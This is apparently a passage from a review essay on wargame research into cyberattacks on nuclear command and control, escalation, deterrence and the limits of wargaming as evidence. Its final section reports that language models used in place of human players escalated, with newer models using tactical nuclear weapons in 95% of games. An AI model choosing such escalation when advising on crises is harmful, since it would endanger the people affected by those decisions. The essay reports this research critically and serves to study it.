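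Other teams looked for ways to retaliate even if they lost their NC3. Some chose predelegation, giving lower commanders authority in advance to launch nuclear weapons. Others wanted automated launch, or a "dead hand" system that would retaliate without an order from the leaders. In scenario 1, one team with both cards planned to let lower commanders retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and to tell Other State about this policy. A team with only a vulnerability planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own if Other State used nuclear weapons or if "we lose the war".

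These arrangements were meant to deter Other State, which would have less reason to cut off Our State's leaders if it knew that doing so would not stop a launch. But they make an accident more likely, because a commander who loses contact with the capital may have to decide alone whether the cause is a cyberattack or a broken cable. If Other State had taken the same precautions, a team that disabled its NC3 would have set off the retaliation it was trying to prevent. The players never had to face this, since nobody played Other State. One team with both cards seems to have seen a danger of this kind, and left Other State's NC3 alone "to avoid unintended effects".

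The paper says that "many" vulnerable teams turned to predelegation or automation, but gives no number. The form had no box for either measure, so the only evidence is what teams happened to write down. That shows that experienced people will propose such measures within a few hours, but not how often.

### How the two findings fit together

A real government would find an exploit like this very hard to get. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* says the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it is impossible to overstate. In her 2026 article, Schneider called command posts the hardest cyber targets and the most dangerous. An attacker would have to tap fibre-optic cables on the enemy's soil or intercept encrypted signals at close range. But governments keep the number of command posts small to prevent an unauthorised launch, which makes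 each one more valuable to an attacker. Schneider now thinks hackers are more likely to corrupt data until operators no longer trust their warning systems, a scenario the International Crisis War Game did not test.

The 2023 paper recommends spreading nuclear command over more sites and connections so that no attacker can be confident of disabling all of it. This recommendation follows from the finding about the exploit, but the games did not include an unreliable exploit, so they did not test whether doubt would have stopped players from using it.

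The finding about the exploit is consistent with the "fizzle" finding because the two papers measured different things. The 2022 paper looked at cyber operations in general, which every team could use, and at the overall violence of the crisis, which eight nuclear attacks among 97 teams hardly change. The 2023 paper looked at one weapon that only some teams had. An enemy whose bank or air base is hacked can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, so both sides have the same reason as before to avoid nuclear war. The exploit seemed to remove the enemy's ability to retaliate, if only temporarily, in a crisis between two otherwise equal countries.

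Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) made much the same distinction in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, before the first of these games. They argued that cyber operations usually work alongside other kinds of power and do little on their own, but that attacks on nuclear weapons or nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) during a nuclear crisis undermine deterrence and make war more likely.

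## How much can wargames prove about real crises?

Both findings describe what people decided in a game that lasted about three hours. Whether they hold in a real crisis depends on external validity, which is how far behaviour in a game matches behaviour in the real world. The "fizzle" finding is more likely to be wrong for this reason, because it concerns how much violence teams chose, and anything that makes players calmer or more reckless than real leaders distorts it directly. The NC3 finding compares teams that had the exploit with teams that did not. If the game makes everyone a little too reckless, the gap between the two groups may remain. There would be no gap if real leaders were so unwilling to use nuclear weapons that an exploit did not affect their decisions.

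### One move and no opponent

In the International Crisis War Game, nobody played Other State and each team wrote only one plan per scenario. The game therefore could not produce the spiral that people usually picture as escalation, in which each side answers the other's last move with something slightly worse. Its designers acknowledged that it suited the study of immediate responses and not of escalation dynamics. This limits the "fizzle" finding, because even if players did not see their own cyber operations as a step towards more violence, an enemy whose air base they had hacked might have seen them that way.

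SIGNAL, a game that thousands of people have played, suggests that researchers can run an experiment with live opponents. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes three fictional countries, Orange, Green and Purple, whose players trade, form alliances and attack one another over several rounds. The researchers randomly assign the starting conditions, and the rules fix what each capability costs and does, which leaves less to the organisers' judgement. Analysts can label each round, for example as "conventional conflict" or "nuclear attack", to track how a crisis escalates or de-escalates.

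Letchford and colleagues concede that SIGNAL lacks the battlefield realism of a tactical wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that seminar games offer. Researchers can use it to follow an escalation spiral, but its players resemble a real cabinet less than many of Schneider's did.

Leaving out adjudication also had an advantage, because nobody could steer the International Crisis War Game towards a particular result once play had begun. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, warn that a white cell can steer a game towards the result its sponsor wants, for instance to justify a weapons programme. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, describes less deliberate steering by adjudicators who are short of time and have their own teaching or research goals.

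### Decisions without real deaths

Nobody dies in a wargame, but Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argued in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* that wargames come closer to real decisions than other research methods do. They reasoned that games immerse people more deeply, that elite players resemble real decision-makers more than the usual survey sample does, and that players have to argue with one another, as officials do, and live with the consequences of their choices.

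Tecott, then an assistant professor at the Naval War College, admired the article but was not convinced on this point. She argued that a wargame can be more lifelike than a survey without being lifelike enough to support claims about the real world. In her view, it is "still a leap" to assume that players think as policymakers would under the strain of a decision that affects whole cities and millions of lives. Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors had invited other researchers to test their claims.

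Only some of the four reasons apply to the International Crisis War Game. Its players argued in groups and many had worked in government, but they never learned what their plans had achieved, so the argument about consequences hardly applies. The best evidence of immersion is that players understood the scenario much better than people who read it in a survey. That supports the claim that wargames are more lifelike than surveys, which Tecott did not dispute.

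Players don't feel the fear they would in a real crisis, so they may find it easier to order a nuclear strike than a president would. But they also feel none of the anger or panic that might drive a president to order one. The rate of nuclear use in a real crisis of this kind could therefore be higher or lower than in the game.

Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors advised researchers to use games to explain why things happen, not to predict what will happen. Tecott thought that this understated what games can do. She reasoned that if repeated runs of a game show that a factor causes a behaviour, we should also revise our estimate of how likely that behaviour is when the factor is present. That seems right for the exploit. The game can't give the odds of nuclear war, but it is a reason to think that the odds rise when one side believes it can switch off the other's nuclear forces. How much they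 rise outside this scenario is uncertain, because players' behaviour may depend on the "road to war" that the organisers wrote.

### Precise answers about the wrong people

Adding players makes an average more precise, but it doesn't correct for players who differ from real leaders. If real leaders are more cautious than the people in the room, adding another 500 similar people won't remove that difference from the results.

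This is part of a longer dispute between experimental and traditional wargamers. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues argued in *Next-generation wargames* (*Science*, 2018) for running games as experiments that produce large datasets. Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues replied in a letter to the same journal, *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (2019). Many traditional wargamers put realism first, and would rather watch a few well-chosen experts work through a hard problem than collect hundreds of decisions from people who will never face it.

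Goldblum and Reddie agree that such games are useful for teaching and for exploring a new problem, but they object that governments then treat the outcome as an answer. Most traditional games are run only once, without a comparison game, so they show "a" potential future rather than the most likely one. Goldblum and Reddie propose experimental wargames, in which some teams play without the weapon under study.

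Traditional games have still sometimes anticipated events well. In the 1964 Sigma games, which Schneider described to the Hoover Institution, some of President Johnson's most senior advisers played out a war in Vietnam. The games showed that gradual escalation would be slow, expensive and not very effective, but the players recommended it anyway. The example supports using senior players and a well-informed control team, although people are more likely to remember games that came true. It also shows that officials may not act on what they learn in a game.

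Traditional games also leave poor records. According to Schneider, reports from the 1960s often contained verbatim notes, whereas modern ones are summaries written for a sponsor and tend to omit embarrassing moments. That may be why the official report on the 2019 Defend Forward game leaves out the mistaken attribution that Joe Weiss described. For the International Crisis War Game, Schneider and her colleagues had to publish the design and the data.

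That game was also unusually rigorous for the field. League and Dawson found in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had too few control runs and had not properly tested their results for statistical significance. Schneider and colleagues used a control group and random assignment, but they also published the nuclear-use figures without significance tests.

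None of this shows that the players resembled leaders. Schneider replies that experience matters less than one would expect. She told the Hoover Institution that many undergraduates play games about "big strategy" much as senior practitioners do, while expertise counts for more in technical or tactical games. But a three-hour game with a one-page form may leave experts little room to use what they know. If so, the similarity comes from the game and would disappear in a real crisis.

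Her other observation is a bigger problem for the NC3 finding. NATO players generally understood the risks of counterforce, but when she ran the same game in South America, military officers were more likely to attack nuclear forces early and aggressively. She suggested this was because they had not had fifty years of discussion about nuclear stability. If she meant the International Crisis War Game, which had sessions in Norway and Argentina, the main behaviour studied in the 2023 paper varied with who was playing. Most of the Argentine teams also had the exploit, so this difference between groups of officers could account for some of the exploit's apparent effect.

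### The special problems of cyber games

Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter, one of whom helped build the Naval War College games, criticised cyber wargames in the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021). They argued that two features of cyberspace undermine games about it: the technology changes constantly, and knowledge about cyber weapons is scattered among organisations that don't share it.

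The software, protocols and organisations in each sector changed between the Newport infrastructure games of 2017 and 2019, and financial companies moved quickly to cloud computing. The designer of a naval game, by contrast, can assume that the ocean works as it did last year. If players seem bolder in the later infrastructure game, the difference could therefore reflect changes in the networks as well as in the players.

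Scenarios are limited because designers have to choose which parts of cyberspace to include. A game that leaves out an important dependency may miss the event that would have mattered most, and a game in which everything happens through computers pushes players to treat cyber operations as the answer.

Secrecy leaves cyber wargames with poor data. Conventional wargames use agreed figures for things like a missile's range and its chance of hitting, but no such figures exist for malware. The US military keeps its data in separate, highly classified programmes, and security companies hold theirs privately. When a player launches a cyberattack, the white cell may have to make up the result on the spot. The specialists who could help often know only one part of the field and describe it in terms the other players don't understand.

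Kollars and Schechter recommend being open about these gaps and using simple stand-ins for real tools, such as cards that players can understand quickly without arguing about how the hack would work. The exploit in the International Crisis War Game was one such stand-in. It meant the organisers did not have to model Other State's networks, so the game did not go out of date between 2018 and 2020.

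Even a simple card has to state how well the weapon works. Kollars and Schechter warn that a bad estimate gives players too much or too little confidence in cyber operations, and the 2023 paper set out to explain that confidence. Players read that the exploit would probably succeed. A real president would get that judgement from an agency whose evidence few others could check, and might trust it more or less than the players did. The game shows how a trusted exploit can affect a cabinet's decisions, but not how often a real cabinet would trust one.

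### Tantalus: watching a threat work

Another research group has since studied cyber operations with live opponents. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, describe Tantalus, a successor to SIGNAL. Their data come from 394 games of Tantalus with 1,090 players. Tantalus addresses an old problem in deterrence research. If one country threatens another and no attack follows, an observer can't tell whether the threat worked or nobody had planned to attack.

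In Tantalus, a player first chooses an action, such as a cyberattack, and then receives any threats that other players have made. If a threat is relevant to the planned action, the player may change the action before it takes effect. The researchers record a success for deterrence when a player who had chosen to attack backs down after receiving such a threat.

When threatened, players who had planned a cyber operation were as likely to back down as players who had planned a conventional attack. But other players made threats to stop cyber operations far less often than to stop conventional attacks, as though they thought cyber operations were inevitable. Threats of a cyberattack changed fewer players' minds than nuclear threats did.

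Players got a chance to reconsider when they faced a relevant threat, but Booth and Reddie do not mention a comparison group who could reconsider without one. Some of those who backed down may have had second thoughts regardless of the threat. That probably affects cyber and conventional plans alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the count of successes. Players also decided for themselves when to make a threat. If they threatened cyber operations only when they expected the threat to work, the rare threats in the data would look more effective than routine ones would be. The article gives no rates or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how large a difference is consistent with "as likely."

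Even so, Tantalus helps in assessing several of the Newport results. Its players made few threats against cyber operations, which fits the muted reactions of the 2011–2016 teams, and unlike those teams, they were not drawn from a small circle of American officials. Cyber threats were also weak in Tantalus, which is evidence against the hope of some teams in the International Crisis War Game that a secret attack would impress Other State. Booth and Reddie report nothing on attacks against NC3, so their results neither support nor challenge the most dangerous Newport finding.

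According to Goldblum and Reddie, the SIGNAL game gave some support to the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely, because players use them in place of larger ones. Players in Schneider's game similarly described the cyber exploit as a milder option, and the teams that had it were the ones that used nuclear weapons. The weapons are different, but in both games a capability that looked limited made players less likely to show restraint.

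Booth and Reddie accept that nobody knows how well game results carry over to real policymakers. They defend the method by arguing that "the alternative to wargaming data is no data at all". This is fair for nuclear war between major powers, but less so for ordinary cyber operations, which governments carry out all the time.

### Real conflicts and an angrier audience

*Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* found a separation between cyber operations and military force in the war in Ukraine. This supports the 2022 paper's finding that cyber operations do little to drive violence, but counts against the other half of the paper, the players' plans to combine cyber operations with military force. Schneider told The Record that cyber operations in the world have tended to follow violent conflict rather than lead to it.

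The war in Ukraine can't test the NC3 finding, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Russia and Ukraine were also unequal, unlike Our State and Other State in the wargames. A weaker country that doesn't answer a cyberattack with force may be angry enough to do so but lack the means.

The peacetime restraint that Healey and Jervis found also has two possible explanations. Victims may not think cyberattacks warrant a violent response, as Schneider's games suggest, or attackers may avoid the attacks that would provoke one. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because players in Tantalus dropped planned cyber operations when someone threatened them. If attackers' caution explains the restraint, a reckless attacker could end the "fizzle."

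Evidence of a stronger desire to retaliate is limited. In an exercise described in The Republic of Agora (2025), participants put recovery at home first but disagreed about whether the American public would need to see a sharp response abroad. One thought a cyber or covert reply would be useless because nobody would know about it: "A physical visual—that's how the American people are." Another wanted a proportional response that would still cause "real pain to the Kremlin", but the group struggled to say what that would be.

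This was a disagreement, not a decision to strike, so it does not overturn the Newport findings. But it does point to a pressure that Schneider's International Crisis War Game left out, since no one in the game played the voters. Even if leaders feel as detached from a cyberattack as Schneider thinks, they may still face voters who want a physical strike in response.

### Cheaper attacks and artificial players

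Booth and Reddie note that AI tools are making it easier to enter the cyber domain. The International Crisis War Game assumed one known adversary with capabilities equal to the players' own. If many more groups can mount a serious attack, a government in a crisis will have more suspects to sort through, and its situation will be closer to the confusion Weiss described in 2019 than the game was.

AI could also make wargames cheaper by replacing the players, but Schneider doubts that it can stand in for people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), she, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. The simulated advisers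 rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. These are old models, and the researchers expected better ones to hold more realistic discussions.

A model's instructions also affect how violently it plays. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, discuss an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which newer models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of their games. Yet Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused the design of another such study and cut escalation substantially with two simple, non-technical changes. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models produce data about models, not people. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, help adjudicators and sort through notes afterwards,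 and leave the decisions to human players.
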